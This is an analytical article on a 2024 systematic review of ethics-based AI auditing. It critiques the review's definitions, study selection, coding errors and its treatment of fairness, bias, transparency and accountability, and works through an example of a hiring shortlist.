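# Ethics-based AI auditing: the systematic review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024)

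## What ethics-based AI auditing is and what the review asked

Ethics-based AI auditing is a structured process that checks whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, acts consistently with stated ethical principles. In *Ethics-based AI auditing* (2024), Joakim Laine, Matti Minkkinen and Matti Mäntymäki carried out a systematic literature review of 93 academic studies on the subject, which they found, screened and analysed by rules fixed and reported in advance. About nine in ten of the studies discuss fairness, but most of the ethical principles have no established definition. The studies mainly offer technical tools for fairly narrow problems.

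### Auditing, internal and external

An auditor compares something with a standard and reports the result to people who need to rely on it. In IT auditing, the parent field of AI auditing, the auditor collects evidence about a computer system's risks and controls at a given time. Laine and colleagues start from two professional definitions. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes internal auditing as independent assurance and advice that improves an organisation's risk management, control and governance. The IEEE, an engineers' association, defines an audit more narrowly as an independent evaluation of whether software conforms to the applicable regulations, standards and specifications.

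The review separates internal from external audits mainly by what information the auditor can access. Internal auditors use information from inside the system, such as training data and intermediate versions of the model. External auditors usually have only public information and the system's outputs. For example, an external auditor could test a recruitment tool by submitting pairs of near-identical CVs and comparing the scores, while an internal auditor could also look at the past hiring decisions the tool learned from. "External" can also refer to who employs the auditor. A consultancy hired by the developer is external in that sense but may get full access to the system.

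Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that the auditor may be a government body, a contractor or a special unit within the company, provided that the audit is independent of the normal chain of command. They distinguish audits of the reasons behind a system's decisions (functionality audits), of its source code (code audits) and of the effects of its outputs (impact audits), and recommend combining all three.

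An ethics-based audit checks an AI system against ethical principles, whereas other audits check it for legality, accuracy, efficiency or safety. A bank's credit model may be lawful and accurate but still give rejected applicants no explanation they can understand, and an audit against a principle of explicability would record that as a failure. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, limit the ethical part to what an organisation ought to do beyond existing regulation. The distinction from safety audits is less clear, because most lists of ethical principles include preventing harm.

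Outside this literature, people use "audit" more loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that laws and policies use "audit" for both a company's self-assessment and a rigorous review by independent outsiders.

### Two rival definitions

In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan define an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on stakeholders' rights and interests, and of the features or situations that cause it. A stakeholder is anyone the algorithm could affect. The auditor describes the setting in which people use the algorithm, lists the interests at stake, and scores the algorithm on metrics such as societal bias, accuracy and explainability. A "relevancy matrix" then shows how relevant each metric is to each interest. For an essay-grading program, societal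 bias is highly relevant to a student's interest in non-discrimination but has little relevance to the student's privacy. A poor score on a highly relevant metric indicates a likely harm.

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. The principles can come from a public guideline, or the organisation can write its own, so long as they are coherent and justifiable. Mökander and colleagues credit the idea of ethics-based auditing to a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others.

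Suppose a bank adopts the principle that its loan-risk scores must not be skewed against any ethnic group. An auditor tests the scores, finds no skew, and reports that the tool is consistent with the principle. But the loan officers refuse minority applicants with middling scores and invite other applicants with the same scores to an interview. An audit of the kind that Brown and colleagues propose would report a harm. They use the example of a loan officer to show that damage may come more from how the officer uses the tool than from its statistics. An audit of the second kind would catch the problem only if the bank's principles covered the officers' decisions.

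Laine and colleagues call the first definition consequentialist, meaning that it judges by consequences, and the second deontological, meaning that it judges by duties and rules. The labels fit loosely. Brown and colleagues count infringements of rights as well as damage to interests, and Mökander and colleagues want auditors to measure impact. Checking a principle like "prevent harm" also requires looking at consequences. In practice, an auditor using the first definition starts with the affected people, while one using the second starts with the stated principle.

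The review adopts the second definition because its authors wanted to know how the literature understands ethical principles. The definition suits that question, but it makes the results depend a good deal on which list of principles one uses.

### The two lists of principles

Laine and colleagues use two. The first comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent group that the European Commission set up and that published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. According to these guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and the ethical part rests on four principles:

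- Respect for human autonomy: AI systems should complement people, without subordinating or manipulating them.
- Prevention of harm: systems should neither cause nor worsen physical or mental harm, and should not be open to malicious use.
- Fairness: this covers substance (freedom from bias and discrimination, equal opportunity) and procedure (the ability to contest a decision and seek redress).
- Explicability: a system's purposes and capabilities should be open, and its decisions explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect.

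The expert group then turned the four principles into seven requirements that were more concrete. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki chose the guidelines because they have institutional standing and the AI industry knows them well.

The second list comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, also from 2019. They found eleven ethical principles in 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, with the documents converging around five of them. They searched grey literature, meaning documents issued outside academic and commercial publishing, and excluded academic and legal sources, although Laine and colleagues write that the study used academic literature. The review therefore takes a scholarly summary of principles declared by companies, governments and other organisations and applies it to academic writing.

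| List | Contents | Use in the review |
|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG, four principles | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability | Selecting studies |
| AI HLEG, seven requirements | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; accountability | Selecting studies |
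| Jobin framework, five most common principles | Transparency; justice and fairness; non-maleficence (doing no harm); responsibility; privacy | Analysing studies |
| Jobin framework, six less common principles | Beneficence (doing good); freedom and autonomy; trust; sustainability; dignity; solidarity | Analysing studies |

Laine and colleagues wanted a second list partly to avoid the circular reasoning of selecting and analysing studies by the same criteria. The two lists still overlap heavily. Explicability is close to transparency, and prevention of harm is close to non-maleficence.

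Mökander and colleagues, following Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, instead report that the guidelines converge on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Two of those, beneficence and autonomy, are not among the five most common principles in the Jobin framework. *Ethics Testing* (2026), a proposal for testing generative AI systems for harms, uses a later review of guidelines that identified 17 principles. Because the principles vary by source, the review might have emphasized other themes if it had used a different list.

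### The two research questions

In plain words, the review asks:

1. When academic studies of ethics-based AI auditing write about fairness, transparency and the other principles, what do they mean by them? The authors call each such understanding a conceptualization.
2. What do the studies give to the people they address or mean to benefit, from developers to the general public? The authors call this a knowledge contribution, and it may be guidance, a tool or method, or greater awareness and control.

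Both questions are about the literature on AI auditing. Laine and colleagues did not observe any audits, and they leave the practical side of auditing to future research. They also choose not to define ethics in the abstract or propose their own principles, an approach they call pragmatic. The review describes how scholars discuss auditing AI for fairness, but not how often companies do it or whether it works.

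### Where the review came from

Much of the review's design comes from *Ethics-based AI auditing core drivers and dimensions* (Laine, 2021), a master's thesis completed at Turku on 29 October 2021. Minkkinen and Samuli Laato supervised it. The thesis covered 50 ethics-based studies and already used both lists of principles, one to select the studies and the other to analyse them. Its four research questions were how the literature discusses the principles, what the main "drivers and dimensions" of auditing are, who the stakeholders are, and who should carry out the audits. The article keeps the first, changes the third to what stakeholders gain, and drops the other two as research questions.

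The definition also changed. In the thesis, Laine introduced ethics-based auditing with Brown and colleagues' definition, which is about negative impact, even though the main question was already about principles. The article removed this mismatch by using Mökander and colleagues' definition instead.

The authors did the research within the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) project, funded by Business Finland, the Finnish state's innovation funding agency, through its AI Business programme. The journal *Information & Management* received the manuscript on 17 December 2022 and a revised version on 25 April 2024, accepted it five days later, and put it online on 1 May 2024. The first submission came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and large language models appear in the article mainly as a subject for future research.

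Laine is the first author. The article's authorship statement credits Mäntymäki, the corresponding author, with supervision, funding, project administration and resources, and with helping to write and revise the draft. It also credits Mäntymäki with work on conceptualization, methodology and formal analysis. Only Laine is credited with data curation, and Laine and Minkkinen share credit for the investigation.

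### The objection that principles are too vague

An ethical principle doesn't specify how to test whether a system meets it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that this undermines audits against principles in two ways. First, a technology company and its external auditor may understand respect for autonomy differently, and so reach different results from the same evidence. Second, even if they agreed on the meaning, it would still be unclear what in an algorithmic system would show that the principle is present.

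One of their cases, which they use for a different purpose, shows that an auditor told only to check for "fairness" could defend opposite verdicts on the same system, depending on how the word is interpreted. A widely used American health-risk algorithm used spending on health care as a proxy for medical need. It looked equally well calibrated for Black and White patients when its scores were compared with spending, but it rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were just as sick, because spending reflects need only among people who can get care.

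Ratti and Graves would replace principles with capabilities, a concept from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for what people are actually able to do and be. Their auditor asks which circumstances a person needs in order to benefit from a system, such as insurance or transport to a clinic, and then checks whether the designers took them for granted. They are equally critical of audits that only measure discrimination between groups, because measures of fairness can be incompatible and developers may pick the most convenient one. They include Brown and colleagues in this criticism, which seems unfair because *The algorithm audit* covers privacy, misuse and social context, and also criticizes narrow technical notions of fairness.

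Laine and colleagues already concede much of the objection. They treat principles as a starting point, write that abstract principles "require significant translation work", and want the field to develop practical principles and eventually standards. Their chosen definition also helps to meet the objection. In the scheme of Mökander and colleagues, the auditor works from a baseline set beforehand, and the organisation has to say which definition of fairness it is using and justify the choice in public. The company and the auditor can then settle any disagreement about meaning before the test begins. On the second point, the definition concerns how an entity behaves, so the auditor does not have to find autonomy inside the model.

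The first of these answers is only partly convincing. A company that chooses its own baseline can choose an easy one. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this, describing "ethics shopping", in which an organisation mixes principles from different sources to justify what it already does. They expect publicity to counteract this, but publicity only exposes a convenient choice to criticism and does not prevent it. Mökander and Floridi list the lack of consensus on high-level principles first among their 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing.

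Still, the capability approach needs the same kind of translation. To audit a medical tool, Ratti and Graves first replace Nussbaum's definition of bodily health, which they consider too focused on outcomes, with one built from Jennifer Prah Ruger's work. The vagueness of a bare principle is a reason not to audit against it, but only a weak reason to prefer another idea that is just as general.

The record of translating ethical principles into practice is poor. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) cites a study of 70 AI ethics guidelines, which found that they largely leave out how to apply their principles to actual technology. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that such guidelines have changed the design of AI systems. It also cites surveys in which developers understand at least some of the ethical issues but report pressure to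 put performance and innovation first.

More recent proposals try to close the gap from the technical side. *Ethics Testing* proposes turning each principle into criteria for what software tests must cover, much as existing fairness tests take their criteria from types of discrimination. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) argues that auditors should concentrate more on the finished application, where the purpose, users and applicable rules are known, than on the general-purpose model underneath. If that is right, the vagueness of the principles depends partly on what is being audited. "Do good" is close to meaningless as a test for a model that can serve any purpose, but it means somewhat more for a program that selects diabetes patients for meal deliveries.

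## How the 93 studies were selected, and how sound the selection is

Laine and colleagues selected their studies by searching databases, screening the results twice, following up reference lists, and separating the ethics-based studies from the rest. They reported these steps according to PRISMA, a standard checklist of what to disclose in a systematic review. PRISMA covers reporting, so a review can follow it and still miss relevant studies.

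### Search and screening

A record had to contain the word "auditing" and at least one of seven other terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "deep learning", "machine learning", "black box", "algorithmic" or "algorithm". Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki left out "ethics" because a study can deal with ethical issues without using the word. They picked out the ethics-based studies by hand at the end.

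Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki searched two databases that cover many disciplines, Scopus and Web of Science, and two computing and engineering libraries, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. They searched full texts in the two libraries but could search only titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus and Web of Science. The searches returned 3,331 records.

Studies had to be peer-reviewed journal articles or conference papers in English, published before March 2022, that addressed the auditing of AI. A study could cover only part of an audit, such as a tool for detecting bias. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki excluded books, book chapters and reviews, as well as studies about using AI to carry out audits.

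Removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and keywords left 343 studies, and reading the full texts left 110. The authors then searched the reference lists of the selected studies (backward citation chaining), which added 30 studies for a total of 140. They classed 93 of these as ethics-based and 47 as not.

Laine had used nearly the same procedure in the 2021 thesis. The main change in the article was a later cut-off date.

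| Stage | Thesis (before 2021) | Article (before March 2022) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records found | 2,533 | 3,331 | 798 |
| Left after title, abstract and keyword screening | 259 | 343 | 84 |
| Left after full-text screening | 58 | 110 | 52 |
| Added by citation chaining | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| AI auditing studies | 88 | 140 | 52 |
| Ethics-based | 50 | 93 | 43 |
| Not ethics-based | 38 | 47 | 9 |

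In the thesis, 22% of the studies that passed the first screening also passed the full-text screening. If the earlier decisions stood, the rate for the studies added later was 62% (52 of 84). Newer papers may have been more clearly about auditing AI, but the authors may also have become stricter about titles or more lenient about full texts. They don't discuss the difference.

### Separating ethics-based studies from the rest

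A study counted as ethics-based if it had a sustained discussion of at least one principle or requirement in the AI HLEG guidelines. A single mention was not enough. The other 47 studies could touch on ethics but focused mainly on other topics, such as technical matters.

In the thesis, Laine made this division from titles, abstracts and keywords. The article describes a careful examination of each paper, but the same 50 studies reappear as P1 to P50 in its appendix, and the 43 new ones all date from 2021 or 2022. The examination therefore removed none of the original 50 and added none of the 38 that Laine had set aside. Either the first sorting was very accurate or Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki didn't redo it. Readers can't check which, because the article does not list the 47 rejected studies.

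Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki chose the Jobin framework for the analysis to avoid circular reasoning, and because they found a scholarly framework easier to use for qualitative work than a policy document. But using a second list removes only some of the circularity. Fairness is on both lists, so a study that discusses fairness at length automatically enters the sample and then counts towards the fairness total. If none of the 47 other studies discuss fairness, then about 90% of the ethics-based studies discuss it, but only about 60% of all the AI auditing studies do. The lower figure is the better measure of how much of the AI auditing literature is about fairness.

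### What the search missed

Two of the best-known studies in the field came from citation chaining rather than the keyword search. One is *Gender Shades* (P29), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The other is the 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (P46) of an American health-risk algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need.

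In the thesis, Laine suggests that the search missed the chained studies because of human error in screening and gaps in the databases. The search string is another likely reason. Laine writes that the search combined the keywords with both "auditing" and "audit", but the search strings printed in the thesis contain only "auditing". Neither *Gender Shades* nor the Obermeyer study has that word in its title, and a paper that calls its work an "evaluation" or "audit" could easily fail to match.

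Chaining made up for some of this. It supplied 15 of the 50 ethics-based studies in the thesis. The article's appendix has the same 15 (P29 to P35 and P43 to P50) and no later ones, even though Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki write that they screened the reference lists of all 110 studies. The totals also add up exactly if they kept the thesis's 88 studies and added 52 from the databases. Most likely, they did not repeat the chaining for the larger sample. They may have repeated it and found nothing new, but this would be surprising, since the first 58 studies had led to 30 others.

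At the thesis's rate, chaining from the 52 newer studies would have added about 27 more, perhaps 13 of them ethics-based. The true number is probably lower, because many of the references would lead back to studies already in the sample. Even if 13 were added and none discussed fairness, fairness would still appear in nearly 80% of the sample. Of the 15 studies that were found by chaining, 13 discuss fairness, which is close to the share among the other studies.

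The omission of Mökander and Floridi's *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* from the 93 studies is harder to explain. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, has both "auditing" and "AI" in its title, and is cited in the review's background section. Laine and colleagues may have rejected it as too short (it runs to five pages), but they give no rule about length.

Missing studies matter most for claims that something is absent. Laine and colleagues report that none of the studies discusses sustainability, dignity or solidarity, and a single missed study could overturn that finding. The claim about sustainability already seems doubtful, because they cite P72, on the European AI Act, for the point that AI can support "socially and environmentally beneficial outcomes".

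The search may also have affected the finding that the literature mainly offers technical tools. A computing paper in the ACM or IEEE library could match if "auditing" appeared once anywhere in its text, but a law or sociology article in Scopus needed the word in its title, abstract or keywords. Half of the 110 studies came from the two computing libraries. The real number of computing papers is probably higher, because when Laine removed duplicates, papers found in both Scopus and a computing library were counted under Scopus. A search that treated all disciplines equally might have found more legal and organisational work.

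### Studies that do not fit the rules

The sample also includes Hong Shen and co-authors' *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) twice, as P60 and P82, so it contains 92 distinct studies.

This duplicate gives one test of how consistent the coding was. Both entries appear under fairness and non-maleficence, but only P60 appears under transparency and autonomy, and only P82 under beneficence. The two codings therefore match on five of the eight principles found in the sample. This is only one paper, but Laine and colleagues report no other test of whether two readers would code a study the same way.

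Two papers match the search string but seem to be about auditing data, not AI systems. P78 concerns "remote data auditing" in cloud computing, where a customer checks that a storage provider has kept the data intact. P59 proposes a protocol for auditing images that sensors collect. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki coded both under privacy and under non-maleficence, whose qualifying terms included "security", "protection" and "integrity". P37, a prototype for detecting cyberbullying on social networks, is also a doubtful inclusion.

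Four entries (P50, P79, P81 and P92) are surveys or literature reviews, although the rules exclude reviews. The authors may have meant to exclude only certain types of publication, since Laine's Web of Science search explicitly allowed reviews. Including surveys is still a problem when the aim is to collect different understandings of a principle, because surveys largely repeat other people's definitions. The authors list 31 conceptualizations of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability. They cite P50 or P79 for eight of these, including two for which P79 is the only source. The definitions are therefore somewhat less varied than they appear.

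The review cites P32, P33, P34 and P48 as preprints or working papers, although its rules require peer review. All four came from citation chaining. Some may have peer-reviewed versions, in which case only the citation is wrong. Four other studies (P86, P87, P89 and P91) come from conferences held in April and May 2022, after the cut-off. None of these eight studies is enough to change a main finding.

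### Errors in the counts

Laine and colleagues give slightly different totals in their section headings and summary table. Counting the studies listed in the appendix resolves most of the differences. The last column below counts the duplicate paper once, leaves out the two data-auditing papers, and adds P40, a study of how image databases represent race and gender, to fairness. Laine and colleagues cite P40 when discussing fairness but did not code it under any principle, an omission carried over from the thesis.

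| Principle | Section heading | Summary table | Studies listed in appendix | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 84 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Transparency | 53 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Non-maleficence | 42 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| Responsibility | 38 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

Fairness stays far ahead and transparency stays second. Non-maleficence loses its small lead over responsibility, so the order of those two principles is not meaningful. The review ranks non-maleficence third in its findings and responsibility third in its discussion. Its conclusion that studies of preventing harm far outnumber studies of doing good still holds, with 39 studies against about 20.

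The article's appendix seems to swap the rows for trust and for freedom and autonomy for the first 50 studies. The thesis lists an audit of Google Search (P28) and Brown and colleagues' *The algorithm audit* (P36) under trust, and a paper on legal liability (P34) under autonomy. The appendix reverses this, although the article's text still cites P28 and P36 on trust and takes a definition of autonomy from P34. Switching the rows back changes each total by only one, but readers who use the appendix to find studies about autonomy will get some of the wrong ones.

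The two appendices also list different research methods for some studies. Eight studies are conceptual in the first appendix but design science or other empirical work in the second, and two are empirical in the first but conceptual in the second. Most studies are empirical in both appendices.

Some of the review's citations are also wrong. References 118 and 119 are both 2020 papers by Deborah Raji and co-authors, and the review swaps them in places, including the entries for P1 and P13. Reference 118 is about auditing facial recognition, and 119 presents SMACTR, a framework for internal audits. References 114 and 115, both by authors named Park, are mixed up in the discussion of trust. These mistakes can mislead someone looking up a source but do not affect the totals.

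### The cut-off date and the authors' own limits

The early 2022 cut-off is a bigger problem than most of these errors, and the review is best read as an account of the field up to then. Nearly half of the sample (43 of the 93 studies) appeared in 2021 or early 2022. At that pace, another 70 to 80 ethics-based studies would have come out between the cut-off and the article's publication in May 2024. The sample also predates ChatGPT and the adoption of the EU's AI Act, which the studies could discuss only as a proposal.

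Laine and colleagues name three main limitations. They looked only for principles on existing lists and only in academic publications. They did not examine how auditors carry out an audit or where internal auditing fits into a company. They also left out technical standards for AI, which were still emerging and would have made the review much more complex. They do not mention the search string or the reliability of the coding as limitations.

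Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki suggest that later reviews could add grey literature, though their sources would then be more mixed. In the thesis, Laine left it out because the database search had already produced a fairly large sample and because a thesis is an academic work. But Laine noted that grey literature makes up a larger share of the writing in a new field, and that technology companies often publish their own work on auditing before academic papers appear. Excluding grey literature leaves out the 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others that Mökander and colleagues credit with the idea of ethics-based auditing.

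### Other reviews of AI auditing

No later review has asked the same questions with a different search, so there is no direct test of the results. The closest earlier review, Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), screened over 500 articles and found 62 audits of algorithms. Laine and colleagues do not cite it, although they write that there are few syntheses of the field. Bandy sorted the audits mainly by the problem they looked for: discrimination, distortion, exploitation or misjudgement. Only discrimination corresponds closely to fairness. Grouping studies by problem gives more prominence to problems other than fairness than grouping them by principle does.

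Funda (2025), in *A systematic review of algorithm auditing processes to assess bias and risks*, searched publications in technology, law and the social sciences and selected 22 studies. Because the review set out to study bias, it can't confirm that bias dominates the field. Laine and colleagues had already found 83 studies that discuss fairness or related terms, so the smaller number shows how much the count depends on the selection rules.

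*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) is a scoping review, which maps a field broadly. It covers audits that look beyond the model itself to how AI systems connect and interact. It allows preprints and industry white papers and sets no date limit, so it avoids two of the Turku review's restrictions. But like the Turku review, it depends on vocabulary, because it excludes evaluations such as benchmarks unless the document mentions auditing. It also excludes ISO and IEEE standards, on the grounds that they are inaccessible or underdeveloped.

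The International Panel on the Information Environment searched more widely than Laine and colleagues did. According to the panel's summary, reproduced in the beSpacific blog post *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, it reviewed 78 articles (including preprints), 21 documents from industry associations and standard-setting bodies, and policies and regulations from 20 countries. Its main conclusions are about the practical side of auditing, which Laine and colleagues left out. The panel calls for internal, external and community auditors to complement each other, and for developers and deployers to give auditors better access to data.

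## What the studies mean by fairness, transparency and the other principles

Laine and colleagues found eight of the Jobin framework's eleven principles in the literature. Justice and fairness appears in 83 of the 93 studies, transparency in 54, non-maleficence in 41, responsibility in 39, privacy in 25, trust in 22, beneficence in 20, and freedom and autonomy in 13. A study counted towards a principle if it used a term from that principle's list and linked the term to AI auditing. The list for justice and fairness has 17 terms, including "bias", "redress" and "access", so the 83 studies cover more than fairness alone. The word "fairness" occurs in 68 studies.

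The review goes further with four concepts (fairness, bias, transparency and accountability) and groups what the studies write about them into 31 definitions.

### Fairness and bias

The most common distinction is between group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness means that groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, receive similar treatment or outcomes, while individual fairness means that similar individuals do. The two can conflict. For example, an employer that shortlists men and women at equal rates may have to reject a man whose CV is as good as a shortlisted woman's.

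Audits usually test for group fairness, and usually with statistics. The auditor picks the groups to protect and a statistic, then checks whether that statistic is roughly equal across the groups. The statistic could be the share of people the system selects (statistical parity), the rate of false positives or false negatives, or the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable (predictive parity). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and called the search for a single one "a wild goose chase". Barlas and co-authors (P4) treat the word "fairness" as a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns.

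The meaning of "procedural fairness" is less settled. In one of the 31 definitions, it concerns methods for understanding how a system reaches a prediction. In another, Laine and colleagues use it as another name for individual fairness. These are different things, since a system can treat similar people alike even if nobody can understand how it reaches its predictions.

Many of the studies understand fairness as the absence of bias, but they also disagree about what bias is. Some define it as any systematic deviation of a system's outputs from what one would expect. Others define it as a skew that causes harm, or as worse treatment of a group that is already disadvantaged. A tool that favours women over equally qualified men, for example, is biased under the first definition, but under the last it is biased only if men are already disadvantaged in that occupation.

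The studies also classify bias by its source. According to the review, the most common division is between cognitive and statistical bias, although it cites only three studies for this. Cognitive bias comes from errors in data collection that give a false picture of reality. Statistical bias arises when the subject matter is linked to structural discrimination. More careful data collection would help with cognitive bias but do little about statistical bias.

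### Transparency and accountability

Some studies use transparency to mean how well people can understand a model without further explanation. Others mean the availability of information, for example about which demographic groups are in the training data. Legal scholars add that people subject to an automated decision should be entitled to meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. A company could publish a simple, readable model and still fail on the last point by not telling applicants that it had used the model on them.

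The literature mostly discusses responsibility as accountability, and few studies define it. Deborah Raji and co-authors describe accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. They place this duty on organisations because algorithms are not moral or legal agents. Loi and Spielkamp (P64) require three elements: responsibility for actions, answerability to someone entitled to hear the reasons, and the possibility of sanctions. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability more narrowly, as reporting how well an algorithm performs on different demographic groups and working to close the gaps. A firm that did this voluntarily would meet their definition, but it would not meet Loi and Spielkamp's unless someone could also penalise it.

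The review is inconsistent about how transparency and accountability relate. It describes transparency as broader in one passage and as part of accountability in others, and it cites the same paper on legal liability (P34) for both claims. The definition it quotes from that paper supports only the second claim.

### The other principles

The review found no clear definition of non-maleficence beyond the idea that AI should do no harm. It describes beneficence as nearly the same thing, citing *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) among others. But Floridi and colleagues write that the two principles seem equivalent but are distinct. In the auditing literature, beneficence is a general goal that auditors do not test directly. Autonomy is also a background concern.

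Trust has two different meanings in the studies. Mohseni and co-authors (P81) define trustworthiness by the positive attitudes a system produces in its users, while Kaur and co-authors (P79) ask whether evidence shows that the system deserves trust. A persuasive but unreliable chatbot could count as trustworthy under the first definition but not the second.

Privacy means protecting personal data from unjustified or illegal collection and use, which can conflict with testing for bias. An auditor can't compare how a system treats men and women without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. Laine and colleagues identify restrictions on collecting such data as the main privacy challenge for fairness audits. The audit itself also creates a privacy risk, because a set of labelled faces or medical records could leak or be used for other purposes.

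Some studies understand fairness as a kind of privacy, in which the system hides attributes such as race and gender from the decision. But an employer that deletes this information entirely can no longer check whether its decisions are fair. One reviewed study (P86) proposes a fairness audit that accounts for data privacy and the secrecy of the model. The review describes this conflict but offers no rule for resolving it.

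### The matrix of definitions

Laine and colleagues sort the 31 definitions by whether they emphasise social or technical aspects, and by whether they concern the process (how people build and run a system) or the outcome (the effects of its decisions). The totals below come from the review, and the breakdown by concept comes from counting its entries.

| Concept | Social, process | Technical, process | Social, outcome | Technical, outcome | Total |
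|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Bias | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Transparency | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Accountability | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 14 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 31 |

Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki conclude that process-oriented approaches dominate, accounting for 22 of the 31 definitions. They suggest that outcomes are often ambiguous and that a bad outcome is hard to trace to its cause without a clear process.

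The breakdown suggests a simpler explanation, which is that transparency and accountability are largely procedural by nature. Of their 13 definitions, 12 fall under process, while those for fairness and bias split almost evenly, 10 to 8. The matrix also leaves out privacy, non-maleficence, trust, beneficence and autonomy. Including non-maleficence, which is about avoiding bad outcomes, might have changed the balance.

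Another problem is that the matrix counts definitions, not the studies that use them. The 31 definitions draw on only 41 of the studies. Counting the studies cited in each cell gives 24 for social-process, 17 for social-outcome, 9 for technical-process and 4 for technical-outcome, with some studies in more than one cell. By this count, social-outcome definitions rank second instead of third.

The size of the smallest cell, technical outcomes, depends on how Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki grouped the definitions. They take its small size as a sign that technical outcomes may be less debated, or may need more discussion. But one of its two entries combines statistical parity, conditional statistical parity, false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity. Listing these separately would have made the cell several times larger.

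The placements rest on judgement, and Laine and colleagues acknowledge that many definitions could fit more than one cell. Some of their choices are hard to defend. They put group fairness, defined by whether groups receive equal benefits, under social process, in the same entry as individual fairness, but they put the statistical measures of group fairness under technical outcome. They classify bias as a technical outcome when it means outputs that deviate from what is expected, but as a technical process when it means results that deviate from social expectations. The matrix is therefore more useful as a list of questions for planning an audit than as a measurement of the literature.

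### One shortlist, four audits

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to draw up a shortlist from 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men are qualified, and the tool shortlists 50 men, 45 of them qualified. Forty of the women are qualified, and the tool shortlists 33 women, 30 of them qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants on the shortlist | 50% | 33% |
| Share of qualified applicants on the shortlist | 75% | 75% |
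| Share of unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 12.5% | 5% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 90% | 91% |

An auditor concerned with technical outcomes checks whether the chosen statistic is equal for men and women. The tool fails on statistical parity, since the women's selection rate is 0.66 times the men's. It passes on false negatives because it rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants in each group, and it comes close to predictive parity. It fails on false positives because an unqualified man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman.

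The employer can't remove every disparity at once. If it shortlisted 50 women, at least 10 would be unqualified, so at most 80% of the women on the list would be qualified, compared with 90% of the men. Mökander and colleagues write that ethics-based auditing helps to identify and communicate the values embedded in a system but doesn't tell people how to act on that information. On this view, the auditor should report all four comparisons and leave the employer to decide which to prioritize and to defend that choice.

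If the audit is about social outcomes, the auditor checks whether the shortlist harms or disadvantages women. Where women are already disadvantaged in the occupation, the auditor could report their lower selection rate as bias, whatever the other figures show. But the same cell of the matrix also defines fairness as similar treatment regardless of protected attributes. An auditor using that definition might approve the tool, because qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted.

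An audit of the technical process requires more than the figures. The auditor needs inside access to examine the training data, the model and how the developers evaluated it. Suppose the tool lowers the score of anyone who has had a career break, and more women than men have had one. The auditor could record this as a fault in the model even though the 75% rates are equal.

The auditor examines the social process by asking who decided what "qualified" means, whether rejected applicants can get an explanation, and who is responsible for mistakes. The label may come from managers who overlooked 20 qualified women, none of whom the tool shortlisted. In that case, the tool found only 30 of the 60 qualified women, so the true rate for women is 50% and the apparent equality came from the managers' error.

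### The missing principles and the focus on bias

Laine and colleagues report that no study mentioned sustainability, dignity or solidarity, which is wrong if taken literally. *AI4People*, which is in the sample as P43, combines 47 principles from six documents into five. Its heading for beneficence includes "Preserving Dignity, and Sustaining the Planet", and its heading for justice includes "Preserving Solidarity". The review quotes two statements about well-being from the paragraph in which Floridi and colleagues discuss dignity and sustainability.

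A possible defence is that a term counted only when a study linked it to auditing. This may be enough for dignity. Solidarity is less clear, because Floridi and colleagues recommend auditing mechanisms and a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks in the same sentence, although the solidarity mechanism seems to be a form of shared insurance rather than something to audit against. They also call for methods to assess whether AI projects are environmentally friendly, which is close to an audit, though they don't call it one.

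Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki do not seem to have applied the rule evenly, either. They coded *AI4People* under beneficence, although its passage on beneficence, like its remarks on dignity, doesn't mention auditing. They did not code it under privacy, even though the word appears in its heading for non-maleficence.

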